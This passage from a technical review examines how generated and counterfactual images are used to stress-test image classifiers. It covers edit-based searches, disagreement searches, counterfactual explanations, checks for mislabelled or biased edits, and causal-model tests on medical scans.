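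perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

The cut-off is 80, so a caption fails if its words (strictly, the words and parts of words the model works with) have an average probability, in this sense, of 1/80 or less. In one example, the dragonfly is first in front of a blurred pond, then "surrounded by tiny orbiting planets" and finally on a porcelain teacup.

Accuracy fell by about 45 points across five collections of images. The pictures became harder with each round, and the average accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers fell from 77.0% after one round to 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. These figures are approximate, because a second analysis, apparently with the same settings, gives 31.6% after three rounds. Accuracy fell by no more than 1% on pictures generated from the plain starting sentence, which rules out the pictures' artificial look as the main cause of the drop. The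 choice of generator still matters in the early rounds. Accuracy after one round was 61.3% with PixArt-Σ, almost 16 points lower than with the standard generator.

ResNet-50 guided the search, but stronger models also failed on the resulting pictures. The same happened when any of five other models guided the search. Training methods intended to make ResNet-50 robust to tiny pixel changes or to different kinds of picture brought no significant improvement. Yin and colleagues saw something similar in segmentation. AugMix, a popular training method, improved one model's score on unedited pictures but lowered its score on pictures with changed materials from 61.5 to 56.8.

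Sivakumar and colleagues also looked for edits that were hardest for all six surrogates. They then tested three other models on the resulting images and compared the results with those for other edits of the same starting image.

| Added element | Pictures all six surrogates found hardest | Change in accuracy of three other models |
|---|---|---|
| Hot-air balloon | 569 | −11.9 points |
| Telephone booth | 166 | −9.4 points |
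| Ceiling | 78 | −3.0 points |
| Headphone | 1 | +4.4 points |
| Salt flat | 2 | +8.3 points |

The researchers attribute this pattern to weaknesses that the models share. But "balloon" is itself an ImageNet class, so in some of these errors the classifier may have named something else that was really in the picture, as with the hats labelled "artifact". A salt flat adds no other object to name. Adding another object or creature also lowered accuracy far more than changing the object's appearance or the setting. A good part of the 45 points may therefore come from the classifiers having more than one object to name.

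This objection applies less to the results for vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture, because a question such as "which animal?" makes it clear what the model should name. The researchers kept only questions whose answer is a physical object and on which at least eight of ten people had agreed. With Gemma-4 12B as the surrogate guiding the search, accuracy fell by about 23 points across the models tested, a large drop but smaller than the one for the classifiers.

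### Whether strange edits matter

One edited caption describes an impossible scene, a dragonfly among tiny orbiting planets. It passed the filter because perplexity measures how natural a sentence is, not whether the scene it describes is possible. The language model is instructed to make edits that are "unusual yet physically plausible", but the method doesn't check whether the resulting image is plausible.

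Sivakumar and colleagues argue that a stress test should push a system beyond its normal conditions, as long as the task stays the same. This is a reasonable way to look for hidden weaknesses. If small round objects around a dragonfly mislead a classifier, berries or water drops might too, but only pictures containing them can test that hypothesis. If a car's pedestrian detector fails on an image of someone among planets, we learn almost nothing about how often it will miss people on the road. The search also favours images that are difficult for the surrogate, so the error rates it produces do not apply to ordinary images.

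A tester with a particular use in mind could keep the search but restrict the edits to the operational design domain, as PromptAttack does. This would allow sleet, roadworks and a cyclist carrying a ladder, but not planets. When a caption combines several edits, the tester would still need to find out which of them matter. Three edits give 2³ = 8 possible captions, since each edit can be included or left out, and comparing the results shows whether one edit causes the failure or only the combination does. Each caption also needs several pictures, because a single picture may be hard to classify for reasons unrelated to its caption. With 16 pictures per caption, as in PromptAttack, the comparison would take 128 pictures.

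## Finding small image changes that alter a prediction

In the Goldilocks method and PromptAttack, a person or language model must describe each change in words. A search can instead use the classifier's output to alter an image little by little until the label changes. The result is a counterfactual explanation rather than a test. Comparing the original and altered images may reveal a property that nobody had thought to test, provided people can see and name the change.

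### The objective

A counterfactual explanation has to lie close to the original and receive a different label. Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, also require it to be a plausible picture of the new class. In practice, many methods add a third term, for realism, to the sum that such explanations share with adversarial examples:

*L*(*f*(*x*′), *y*′) + *λ* × *d*(*x*, *x*′) + *μ* × *r*(*x*′)

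As before, one term (*L*) moves the classifier's output towards the new class *y*′ and another (*d*) keeps the new image *x*′ close to the original *x*. The added term *r* grows as the new image looks less like a real picture, and *μ* sets its weight. Many methods leave out *r* and instead restrict the search to images that a generator can produce.

Without some requirement that the image look realistic, the search usually produces an adversarial example. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by a single brightness step, out of 255, can shift the gap between two classes' scores by 0.00005. If the effects add up, changing all the numbers by one step can shift the gap by almost 10, which is enough to overturn a lead of 5, although nobody would see the difference. The distance term encourages such changes because they are very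 small.

### Keeping the search among realistic images

One remedy is to search a generator's internal representation instead of the pixels. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, encode the image as a short list of numbers *z*, from which a generator *G* can redraw it. They then repeat the step

*z* ← *z* + *η* × ∇*f*(*G*(*z*))

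until the classifier's score for the new class is high enough. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the score rises fastest, and *η* is the step size. For handwritten digits, *z* has 64 numbers in place of 784 pixels, so most small changes to it alter the shape of a stroke. In one example, a classifier had read a 6 as a 0, and the search corrected it by lengthening the stroke at the top left. The method has no distance term. It stays near the original only because it starts there and stops early.

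However, using a generator does not rule out hidden noise. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with an ordinary penalty on distance from the original image. It learned to produce images that looked like the original but received the new label, which is the failure that using a generator was meant to prevent.

Another remedy is to guide the search with a robust classifier, whose training included adversarial examples. Tiny changes have little effect on its output, so the search has to make visible ones. DVCE, a diffusion method from 2022, combines the directions of change from a robust classifier and the model under test, and keeps the result close to the tested model's direction. However, some of the visible change may reflect features used by the robust classifier rather than by the model under test.

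### Searching for disagreement with DiG-IN

*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2024) avoids the second classifier by adjusting the inputs of a diffusion model. Its sampler adds no randomness after the starting noise, so that noise and the encoded text determine the image. The search can therefore calculate how to change those inputs to improve any score that depends on the image.

One such score measures disagreement between two classifiers, *f* and *g*:

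*p*_f(*y* | *x*) − *p*_g(*y* | *x*)

The search's score is highest when classifier *f* is certain that an image shows class *y* and classifier *g* is certain that it doesn't. The search started from a plain prompt, such as "a photograph of a waffle iron", and compared a CLIP classifier with a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet. It found four kinds of image that CLIP misclassified, and the researchers then looked for similar real images on the web.

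| CLIP's label | What the picture shows | CLIP's confidence on two real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Waffle iron | Waffles | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Steel arch bridge | Stone arch bridge | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Wooden spoon | Spoon on a wooden table | 0.94 and 0.99 |
| Space bar | Bar in outer space | 0.81 and 0.40 |

ConvNeXt's confidence in these labels was at most 0.18. This CLIP classifier probably makes these errors because it compares each picture with the text of the class names, so a picture that matches the separate words can score highly. The bridge is the clearest error because ImageNet has a correct label for it, "viaduct", but no class for waffles. CLIP labelled seven of ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of viaducts (14%) "steel arch bridge", so the error also occurs in ordinary data.

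A search that rewards disagreement between two classifiers can miss images that both misclassify in the same way. Disagreement also doesn't show which classifier is right. When Augustin and colleagues compared ConvNeXt with a transformer, they got images of empty wine glasses that one classified as "goblet" and the other as "red wine", and they count both answers as wrong.

DiG-IN was also used for ordinary counterfactual explanations, with a distance term that lets the main object change freely but penalises changes to the background. In a user study, people rated 76% of the results as realistic, against 40% for DVCE. But an edit that keeps the background fixed can't reveal that a classifier relies on it, so other edits kept the object and changed the background, guided by single neurons in a ResNet-50 that earlier work had marked as suspicious. One neuron responded to sand. Removing the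 sand from a photograph of a fiddler crab, while keeping the crab, lowered the network's confidence in "fiddler crab" from 0.93 to 0.04.

### Counting named changes

A single pair of pictures shows what changed one decision. To find a systematic weakness, the tester has to collect many pairs, name what changed in each and count the names. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, make the naming easy by editing one labelled region at a time:

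1. A segmentation model divides each image into regions with names such as "rock" or "tree".
2. An editing function blurs, recolours or replaces one region.
3. The classifier labels the edited image.
4. If the label has changed, the region's name gets one count.

For a name *l*, the count is

CoF(*l*) = Σ 1[the region's name is *l* and *f*(edited image) ≠ *f*(original image)]

summed over all regions in all images, where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

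One test used a small network that recognises actions such as climbing and fishing. It scored 99.4% on its training images, where all the climbers were on rock walls, and 21.4% on test images, where they were on artificial walls indoors. Blurring rock caused 46.2% of all label changes in the climbing class, and blurring trees, the next highest, caused 11.7%. The training images alone were therefore enough to suggest that the network relied on rock. But a region's share of label changes also depends on how often it appears, and almost every picture of a climber contained rock.

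A second experiment shows how much this matters. Hinns and Martens trained a classifier on pictures of horses and zebras after adding watermarks to 10% of the horse pictures, or about 5% of all images. Removing a watermark changed the predicted label in only 1.2% of all images, while blurring trees changed it in 5.3%. When they counted only images that contained the edited region, watermarks ranked first at 24.5%, ahead of trees at 16.3%. The two watermark figures are consistent, since 1.2% divided by 24.5% is 4.9%, close to the share of images with an added watermark.

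Even with the second ranking, someone who did not know about the watermark would have been unlikely to discover it, because "banner" scored 23.8%, close to "rock" at 21.7% and "sand" at 21.2%. The comparison is also uneven. An inpainting model filled in the watermarks, while the other regions were only blurred, and blurring a large region may change the label simply by degrading the image.

The same doubt applies to a test of ResNet-50 on ImageNet images of rowing boats. Replacing the water with grass changed the predicted label for 68.8% of the river regions and 71.5% of the sea regions. This suggests that the classifier relies strongly on water, but in one published example the inpainting model also altered the passengers' faces and wrote text across the grass. Hinns and Martens report no control for this, such as replacing the water with different water.

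Other methods aim for a general description without counting regions. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) looks for one direction in a generator's internal representation that changes the classifier's decision across a whole dataset. *DEXTER* (2025) needs no photographs. It optimises text prompts until the pictures generated from them strongly activate the classifier, and a language model then writes a report on what the pictures suggest.

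### Testing the named concept

Once a change has a name, the tester can make that change on purpose in other images. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, build this check into their method. A vision-language model describes how each counterfactual differs from its original, and a language model condenses the descriptions into candidate rules, such as "glasses lead to the answer 'old'". An image editor then adds the concept to images that lack it and removes it from images that have it. The effect of the concept is

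effect = (1/*n*) × |Σ (*M*(with the concept) − *M*(without it))|

summed over *n* images, where *M* is 1 if the classifier gives the answer in question and 0 if it gives the other one. Opposite effects cancel. If glasses turned ten faces from "young" to "old" and ten others from "old" to "young", the formula would give zero.

Zablocki and colleagues first tried the method on classifiers with a known rule, such as "there is a purple object", using computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes. The method ranked the correct rule first in 11 of 12 cases. In the other case, the true rule was "red metal object", and the method returned "red object" (an effect of 43%) and "metal object" (12%). Combining the two gave the true rule, with an effect of 62%.

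The size of the effect is harder to interpret than the ranking. Correct rules had effects between 24% and 72%, even though a perfect edit following the exact rule should always change the answer. Part of the shortfall probably comes from edits that failed or left a second matching object in the scene, so a low figure doesn't prove that a concept is unimportant.

A harder test used a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right. Every training picture with vehicles on the left was labelled "cannot turn right", a deliberately planted flaw. GIFT reported effects of 51% for dense traffic, 45% for dense traffic in the left lane and 27% for dense traffic close to the car. The left-lane result reflects the planted flaw, but it ranks below dense traffic in general, which sounds like a sensible reason. Dense traffic usually includes vehicles on the left, so the planted flaw may largely explain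 the 51% effect too. Adding vehicles only on the right would separate the two explanations.

This experiment is also the best evidence that naming and testing are worthwhile. In an earlier user study with the same flawed classifier, 35% of the people who saw only the counterfactual images missed the flaw. Zablocki and colleagues also report that methods relying on guesses from people or language models, without counterfactual images, never proposed the flaw.

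Adding or removing glasses changed about 10% of the predictions of a classifier trained to sort celebrity faces into "young" and "old". Altering the glasses along with wrinkles on the forehead and around the eyes changed 27%. Wrinkles are a reasonable sign of age, so only the effect of the glasses suggests a weakness.

### Whether the explanations are faithful

An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the classifier actually decides. Hinns and Martens argue that counterfactuals are always faithful because the label really did change. This holds for the edited image as a whole, but a person's description of the change can still be unfaithful. If a search alters a person's hair, glasses and background together, only the background may have mattered. *Global Counterfactual Directions* notes that leading methods often cannot show which changes influenced the decision.

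Whether a search succeeds depends heavily on its target class. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, ran five methods on nine networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, and tried every possible target class. On digits, a method called PIECE reached 27% of the targets, but it reached at least one target for 79% of the images. It turned a 5 into a 6 in 55% of attempts and a 7 into a 6 in only 9%. A study that tries one convenient target per image can therefore make a method look far better than it is. Any count of the changes found will also include many towards the easy classes and few towards the hard ones, whatever the classifier's weaknesses are.

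Kareem and colleagues did not measure faithfulness directly, since nobody knows the true reasons for a network's decisions on such images. They compared several measures of realism and found little agreement, with a correlation of 0.014 between two of them on the digits. All five methods are older than the diffusion-based ones, so the success rates may not apply to those newer methods, but the disagreement is a reason to distrust any single realism score.

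*Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) checks for hidden noise with a second classifier, trained from scratch to imitate the model under test. An edit counts as genuine only if it changes both classifiers' predictions, because noise fitted to one network's weights should not change the other's prediction. The test images showed a small square whose brightness determined the correct class, but the background's brightness also matched the class in 98% of the training images. For a ResNet-18, four earlier methods had success rates of 0%, 6%, 6.5% and 36%, and the paper's own method had 17.5%. It was about 3,000 times as fast as the method that reached 36%, which matters if a tester needs thousands of edits. Developers can also use the edited images for retraining.

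*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses a similar check but divides by the number of edits that change the original classifier's answer, rather than by all edits. If 40 of 100 edits change the original classifier's answer and 30 of those also change the imitator's, this rate is 75%, while Bender and Morik's is 30%. Neither version fully tests faithfulness. Networks with similar training often share weaknesses to noise, so some noise will pass. The check can also reject a real weakness that the imitator did not learn.

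Chowdhury and colleagues try to improve faithfulness by starting from the classifier's own features, the numbers it computes just before it chooses a label. In this space, the boundary between two classes is flat. Their method moves the image's features straight towards the boundary and across it, stopping at the mirror image of the starting point, and a generator draws a picture for each step. The classifier's own boundary determines the path, which is an advantage over methods that rely on a separate encoder. However, the pictures still come from a trained generator, and the main evaluation measures whether the label changes and how closely the picture resembles the original.

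The more convincing evidence of faithfulness comes from planting flaws, as in the driving experiment, and from deliberately editing images not used in the search.

### From a reliance to an error rate

Searches of this kind can find weaknesses that were not on any list, such as a spoon classifier that responds to the table, but they do not give an error rate. The 24.5% for watermarks is the share of watermarked pictures in which removing the mark changed the classifier's answer. It is not an error rate, because most of those pictures had the right label to begin with.

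The dangerous case is a zebra with a watermark, which the classifier may classify as a horse. A tester could measure this by adding a watermark to each photograph in a random sample of zebra photographs and counting the new errors. Suppose 30 of 200 correct answers (15%) become wrong. If one zebra picture in a hundred has a watermark in use, the watermark causes errors in about 0.15% of zebra pictures. If half of them have one, as might happen on a website that sells photographs, the figure is 7.5%.

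## Checking that only the intended property changed

An edit to a text prompt can change more of the picture than the tester intended. In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion to generate images from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass" and tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on them. It recognised only 2% of the plates. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while almost all the generated plates were empty, even when the prompt didn't mention grass. This difference, rather than the grass, caused most of the errors.

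To separate the two causes, Vendrow and colleagues needed generated plates that looked like ImageNet's. They used textual inversion, which adds a made-up word to the generator's vocabulary. The generator represents each word as a list of numbers, and textual inversion adjusts only the new word's numbers until a prompt with that word helps the generator remove noise from ImageNet's photographs of plates. The new word then stands for a plate as ImageNet shows it, usually with food. They made one such word for each of the 1,000 classes and called the resulting tool ImageNet*.

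| Generated plates | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet* | 90% |
| ImageNet*, in the grass | 75% |
| ImageNet*, empty | 6% |
| Ordinary prompt, in the grass (almost all empty) | 2% |

Grass therefore accounts for about 15 points of the drop and emptiness for 84. The 2% did reveal a real weakness, since the classifier should recognize empty plates too, but collecting photographs of meals on lawns would not have fixed it. Some of the 15 points may also be due to missing food, if food is rarer on the ImageNet* plates in grass than on the others. Counting the plates with food in both sets would settle this.

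The researchers also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass. They report only the predicted class for each picture, so the photographs illustrate the explanation but do not measure the two effects.

A tester can look for such problems by checking whether the label is still correct, whether the requested change is present, whether anything else changed, and whether the image looks real. The tester can also pass images through the generator without editing them and measure how the classifier's accuracy changes.

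### Whether the label is still correct

If an edit removes the labelled object, the test counts a correct answer as an error and makes the model look weaker than it is. The most direct check is to show people a random sample of the edited images.

Prabhu and colleagues asked 15 reviewers about 50 images from LANCE, their caption-editing system, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. The other 5% matter because the measured accuracy drops were only 4.2 to 8.0 points. If 5% of the edited images no longer show the object, and a model with 85% accuracy gets all of those wrong, it loses 0.05 × 85, or about 4.3 points, from bad labels alone. That would cover all of ConvNeXt's drop, about two thirds of the drops for ResNet-50 and ViT-B, and a third of CLIP's. With only 50 images checked, the true share of bad labels could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%.

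Label errors can also distort comparisons between kinds of edit. Changing the background or the kind of picture affected the models' confidence most, but these edits also had the lowest label scores, at 93% each, compared with 99% for changed adjectives. This may be a coincidence, because there were only ten images for each kind of edit.

An object detector can check every image, but people still need to check the detector's accuracy. Sivakumar and colleagues did this for the Goldilocks method by comparing the detector's answers with those of seven people on 699 images generated without the detector's filter. The detector agreed with the people on 521 images, rejected 99 that did show the labelled object, and passed 79 that didn't.

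The paper reports a score of 84% for the detector, but calls it recall in one place and precision in another. Recall is the share of images containing the object that the detector passes, and precision is the share of passed images that contain the object. Readers can calculate both from the published counts.

| If 84% is the | Correctly passed | Correctly rejected | Mislabelled before filtering | Mislabelled after filtering |
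|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 520 | 1 | 11% | 13% |
| Precision | 415 | 106 | 26% | 16% |

The precision reading is more believable, because on the recall reading the detector would have caught only 1 of 80 images without the object, and filtering would have made the set slightly worse. On either reading, between 13% and 16% of the accepted images were mislabelled.

If the mislabelled images are spread evenly, they can explain at most about 16 of the 45 points that classifiers lost. But the method searches for the image with the highest loss, and a picture without a dragonfly will usually have a high loss for "dragonfly". In the worst case, ten images pass the detector, each has an independent 16% chance of being mislabelled, and every mislabelled image has a higher loss than every correctly labelled one. The image with the highest loss would then be mislabelled 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%,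 of the time. The real figure must be lower, because many correctly labelled images also have a high loss.

The size of the test set suggests a milder problem. The first round for ImageNet has 54,008 images from 9,950 photographs, more than five per photograph, so it seems to include all the accepted images and not only the hardest. Selection would then matter mainly in later rounds, which build on the hardest caption. If that caption tends to produce images that hide the object, the captions built on it probably will too, and bad labels would cause part of the fall in accuracy from round to round. Breaking down the 79 mistakes by round would show whether this happens.

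The 99 wrongly rejected images have the opposite effect. Many of them probably show the object partly hidden or in an odd setting, so discarding them makes the test easier.

### Whether the requested change is there

A failed edit hides a weakness because the tester is comparing two nearly identical pictures. If rain lowers a model's score by 20 points but appears in only 70% of the "rainy" images, the measured drop will be about 14 points.

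People who reviewed LANCE's edits rated their success 3.7 out of 5 on average. Background edits scored lowest, at 3.3, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong part of the image. In a separate check of 500 captions, the language model had made the right kind of change in 89%, so some edits were already wrong before the image was generated.

Many testers now leave this judgement to AI models, which can rate edits too highly. In *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026) had two vision-language models and three people per image rate the same 500 edited portraits. For the three image editors they tested, the AI ratings averaged 4.63, 3.90 and 4.60 out of 5, while the human ratings averaged 3.86, 2.97 and 4.12.

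Vendrow and colleagues used CLIP to filter their images for the object and for the requested change, and crowd workers confirmed that this improved both. But the filters kept about 93% of the plain ImageNet* pictures and only 60% of those "in the water". The object threshold was also strict enough to reject a fifth of ImageNet's real photographs. The remaining pictures therefore show objects that CLIP recognises easily, and the model under test may recognise them easily for the same reasons.

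### Whether anything else changed

An unintended change can make a weakness look larger or smaller than it is, or make one appear where none exists. Reviewers can look for unintended changes by comparing each edited picture with its original. LANCE's highest rating, 4.5 out of 5, was for avoiding them.

Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated the comparison. Their method asks a vision-language model to explain its answer, then edits the thing it cited, for example by turning a red traffic light green. Each edit has to pass the following check:

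1. A language model reads the editing instruction and names the target object.
2. A detector and a segmentation model outline that object, in the edited image if the edit adds it and in the original otherwise.
3. A program aligns the two images to correct for small shifts, then marks every pixel where the colour or local structure has clearly changed.
4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it.

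If an edit fails, the editor gets one more try, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The method discards the rest.

The 30% limit is loose. It would rule out an edit that redraws the whole street, but not one that adds a pedestrian who takes up 5% of the picture. The check also misses side effects inside the target's outline, such as a change to a person's face when only the coat was meant to change. It doesn't work for edits such as adding snow or dusk, which are supposed to change most of the picture.

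Two people also judged 128 of the edits. The automatic check matched the first person's judgments on 89.8% of them and the second's on 95.3%, while the two people agreed on 86.7%. However, both people accepted most of the edits, the first at least 100 and the second at least 112, so a check that passed every edit would have matched their judgments at least 78% and 87.5% of the time. The automatic check does better than that, but the sample includes few bad edits to test it on.

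### Biases inherited from the generator

Some extra changes are systematic, because generators learn which properties go together in their training images. When LANCE changed "woman" to "lifeguard" in a caption, the generator also made the person muscular and changed their apparent gender. Changing "people" to "athletes" also changed the people's apparent race. After the reviewers flagged such cases, the researchers checked all 781 images and removed eight more.

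Pictures generated from scratch have the same problem. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) reports that gender-neutral prompts for a CEO, a developer or a police officer produced mostly men, while prompts for a nurse, a hairdresser or a librarian produced mostly women. Of the 12 occupations tested, only teachers were close to balanced. A tester who compares a classifier's results on generated nurses and generated police officers is therefore also comparing mostly women with mostly men.

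Seo and colleagues measured these side effects in three recent editors. They started with 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age groups. Each editor received 20 instructions per portrait, such as to show the person as a senior executive or a cleaner. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin colour or gender. The AI judges found lighter skin in 62% to 71% of the edited portraits, depending on the editor. The share was 72% to 75% for Indian and Black people and 44% for white people.

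These percentages may be too high. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher values mean lighter skin, the AI judges' average ratings for the three editors ranged from 3.46 to 3.64, while people's average ratings of the same images ranged from 3.18 to 3.22. The human ratings still confirmed that the effect differs by race. If a tester used one of these editors to test whether a face classifier does worse on cleaners, the result would partly reflect skin colour.

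One remedy is to add a description of the person's skin, hair and features to the instruction. Seo and colleagues report that this reduced unwanted changes of race in one editor, FLUX.2, but also made the requested edits less successful. However, the reported size of the benefit can't be right. The reductions average 0.87 points across the seven races, but the editor's average score beforehand was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so the average could have fallen by at most 0.62.

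Fairness tests can also be misleading if the generator alters pictures of some groups more than others. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) found more unrequested changes in pictures of men, especially dark-skinned men, and in most cases also in pictures of older people. A classifier that is equally robust for everyone could then appear less robust for these groups because their pictures changed more.

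Testers can record apparent gender, age and skin colour before and after each edit and drop the pairs where any of these changed. But dropping pairs changes the sample. If an editor turns most of the women into men when asked for a construction worker, the remaining pairs will show mostly men, and testers will learn little about how the classifier performs on women.

### Whether the picture looks real

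If the pictures look artificial, accuracy may fall for every kind of edit, including harmless ones. LANCE's reviewers gave its images 4.2 out of 5 for realism. A common automatic measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), is the distance between statistical summaries of the visual features in two sets of images. Compared with the original photographs, LANCE's unedited reconstructions had an FID of 13.6 and its edited images 55.4. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that the edits look fake, because FID also counts intended changes, such as snow added to a street.

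A baseline makes the number easier to interpret. *Falcon* (2026), a study of edited X-rays, reports a baseline distance of 4.08 between real X-rays and other real X-rays, on a similar measure. Edited X-rays scored 6.72, and X-rays with a region blanked out scored 32.74. The study also measured the mismatch along the border of the edited area, which was 0.031 in real images, 0.061 after editing and 0.486 after blanking. The edits are much better than blanking, but they still leave about twice the normal mismatch at the border, and a classifier might react to it.

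Realism alone is also not enough. The comparisons of real and synthetic driving scenes showed that a model can respond differently to a realistic generated picture than to a real one.

### What the generator does without an edit

In the reconstruction control, the generator redraws each image without editing it. If the classifier's accuracy falls on these reconstructions, the generator caused the drop, and the tester should compare the edited images with the reconstructions instead of the originals.

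LANCE's reconstructions barely affected accuracy, but reconstructing a photograph is easier for the generator than editing one. LANCE first tunes the generator to reproduce each photograph from its original caption. Editing replaces that caption, which moves the output away from the tuned reconstruction, so the reconstruction control cannot reveal faults that appear only during editing.

A stricter control would use an edit that shouldn't matter. LANCE includes a similar baseline, which replaces a random word in each caption with another. On the resulting images, ResNet-50 lost 1.0 point, ViT-B 3.5 and CLIP 6.1, while ConvNeXt gained 0.4. The losses from random edits equal more than half of ViT-B's total drop of 6.4 points and about three quarters of CLIP's drop of 8.0. This suggests that the reconstruction control alone is too lenient. It doesn't show that the generator caused the losses,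 because some random words change the scene in ways that matter or make the label wrong.

### Formal tests of counterfactual image models

Some generators take a list of recorded properties instead of a caption and learn how those properties produce an image. *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) proposed three tests for these generators, based on rules that hold in every causal model. Let *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*) be the result of changing a property of image *x* from *a* to *b*.

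- Composition: *f*(*x*, *a*, *a*) = *x*. If nothing changes in the list, nothing should change in the image.
- Effectiveness: the property has the value *b* in *f*(*x*, *a*, *b*).
- Reversibility: *f*(*f*(*x*, *a*, *b*), *b*, *a*) = *x*. Undoing the change should bring back the original.

Composition resembles the reconstruction control, but it measures the change in pixels rather than in a classifier's accuracy. Repeating the test makes small faults visible. In an experiment with coloured handwritten digits, one generator had a composition error of 6.0 after one pass and 17.4 after ten. A version that did not use the original image had an error of 19.0, so after ten passes the first generator had lost almost everything specific to its input.

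No single test is enough. A program that always returns the image unchanged gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, but Monteiro and colleagues measured its effectiveness at 10.5%, about chance level for ten digits. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (Rasal, Kori and colleagues, 2025) reports an example of this among real generators, from an experiment that tested several methods on turning one handwritten digit into another.

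| Method | Composition error | Effectiveness | Reversibility error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffSCM (2022) | 0.41 | 17.0% | 1.31 |
| VCI (2024) | 2.05 | 92.5% | 6.71 |
| Rasal and colleagues, weaker guidance | 0.34 | 97.5% | 2.53 |
| Rasal and colleagues, stronger guidance | 1.20 | 99.9% | 3.17 |

DiffSCM has the best reversibility mainly because it rarely makes the requested change. Stronger guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the requested property, makes edits more successful but preserves less of the original. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) therefore argues that these three scores can identify the best generator only if one generator wins on all of them. With weaker guidance, the new method beats VCI on all three but doesn't beat DiffSCM on reversibility.

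Researchers also disagree about which tests to use. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) omits composition on the grounds that it is ill-defined for guided diffusion models. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adds measures of realism and of whether other properties stayed the same. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) suggests a stricter form of composition, in which the order of several edits should not affect the result.

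Monteiro and colleagues trained a generator on biased data in which each digit's colour was tied to its value, so hardly any digits appeared in an unusual colour. When asked to change only the digit, the generator also changed the colour, and the average colour error rose from 1.3% of the full range to 10.7%. The researchers then gave 1% of the training images a random colour and resampled the data so that digit and colour were independent, which reduced the error to 2.3%. A few counterexamples can therefore be enough to remove most of the error, provided that somebody has recorded both properties and knows they are linked.

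Rasal and colleagues saw the same kind of side effect in photographs of celebrities, where adding or removing a smile sometimes also removed hair or glasses. To reduce this, they gave the generator four more recorded properties to hold fixed: gender, lipstick, baldness and hats.

The classifier that measures effectiveness can have the same bias as the generator. When Monteiro and colleagues trained their checking models on the data with linked colours, accuracy on the digits fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. The ranking of the generators hardly changed, so such a checker may still be good enough to choose between them, but using it to approve individual edits is riskier. Suppose a generator responds to "nurse" by making a man look like a woman, and the checker has learned to recognise nurses partly by their gender. The edit may pass even if the uniform is missing. People who look at a sample of the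 pictures would notice the missing uniform.

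## Comparing counterfactual results with real data from new conditions

A counterfactual image can show the right object and the right change and still mislead a tester, because the model may react differently to a generated change than to a real one. To check for this, the tester has to run the same model on real images from the new condition. Vendrow and colleagues did this with a few photographs of plates, and Leclerc and colleagues did it by rebuilding simulated scenes in a studio. Larger comparisons need many labelled real images, and a tester who had those would have little need for counterfactual ones. Researchers therefore make the comparison where real data exist, to learn how far to trust the method in conditions without real data.

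Synthetic and real results can agree well by one measure and badly by another. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) checks whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together, how far apart they are on average, and whether they rank the models in the same order. It treats matching rankings as the minimum requirement.

### How a deep structural causal model changes a scanner

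Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, made all three comparisons for chest X-rays and mammograms. Their generator is a deep structural causal model, which treats an image *x* as the result of some recorded causes *a*, such as the scanner, and everything else that is particular to the image, *ε*:

*x* = *f*(*a*, *ε*)

Here *f* is a neural network and *ε* includes the patient's anatomy and posture. Rasal and colleagues describe the three steps that produce a counterfactual image:

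1. Abduction: infer *ε* from the image and its recorded causes.
2. Action: replace the cause of interest, which turns *a* into *a*′.
3. Prediction: compute the new image *x*′ = *f*(*a*′, *ε*) with the same *ε*.

Suppose a region of the lung has an average brightness of 120 on one scanner and 95 on another. If that region has a brightness of 130 in a patient's image from the first scanner, the patient's *ε* is +10, and the region's brightness in the counterfactual image for the second scanner is 105. The real network does this for the whole image, using many hidden numbers at several levels of detail. Unlike a caption-based editor, it doesn't need a written description of how the two scanners' images differ.

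### The test on X-rays and mammograms

The X-ray classifiers detected pneumonia, and the mammography classifiers sorted breasts into four density categories. Stammel and colleagues used three network designs (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16) and trained each three times from different random starting points. They trained each X-ray classifier on images from one group only, such as Philips scanners or men, then tested it on new images from that group, counterfactual versions of such images, and real images from the opposite group. They trained the mammography classifiers on images from one scanner and tested them on three others.

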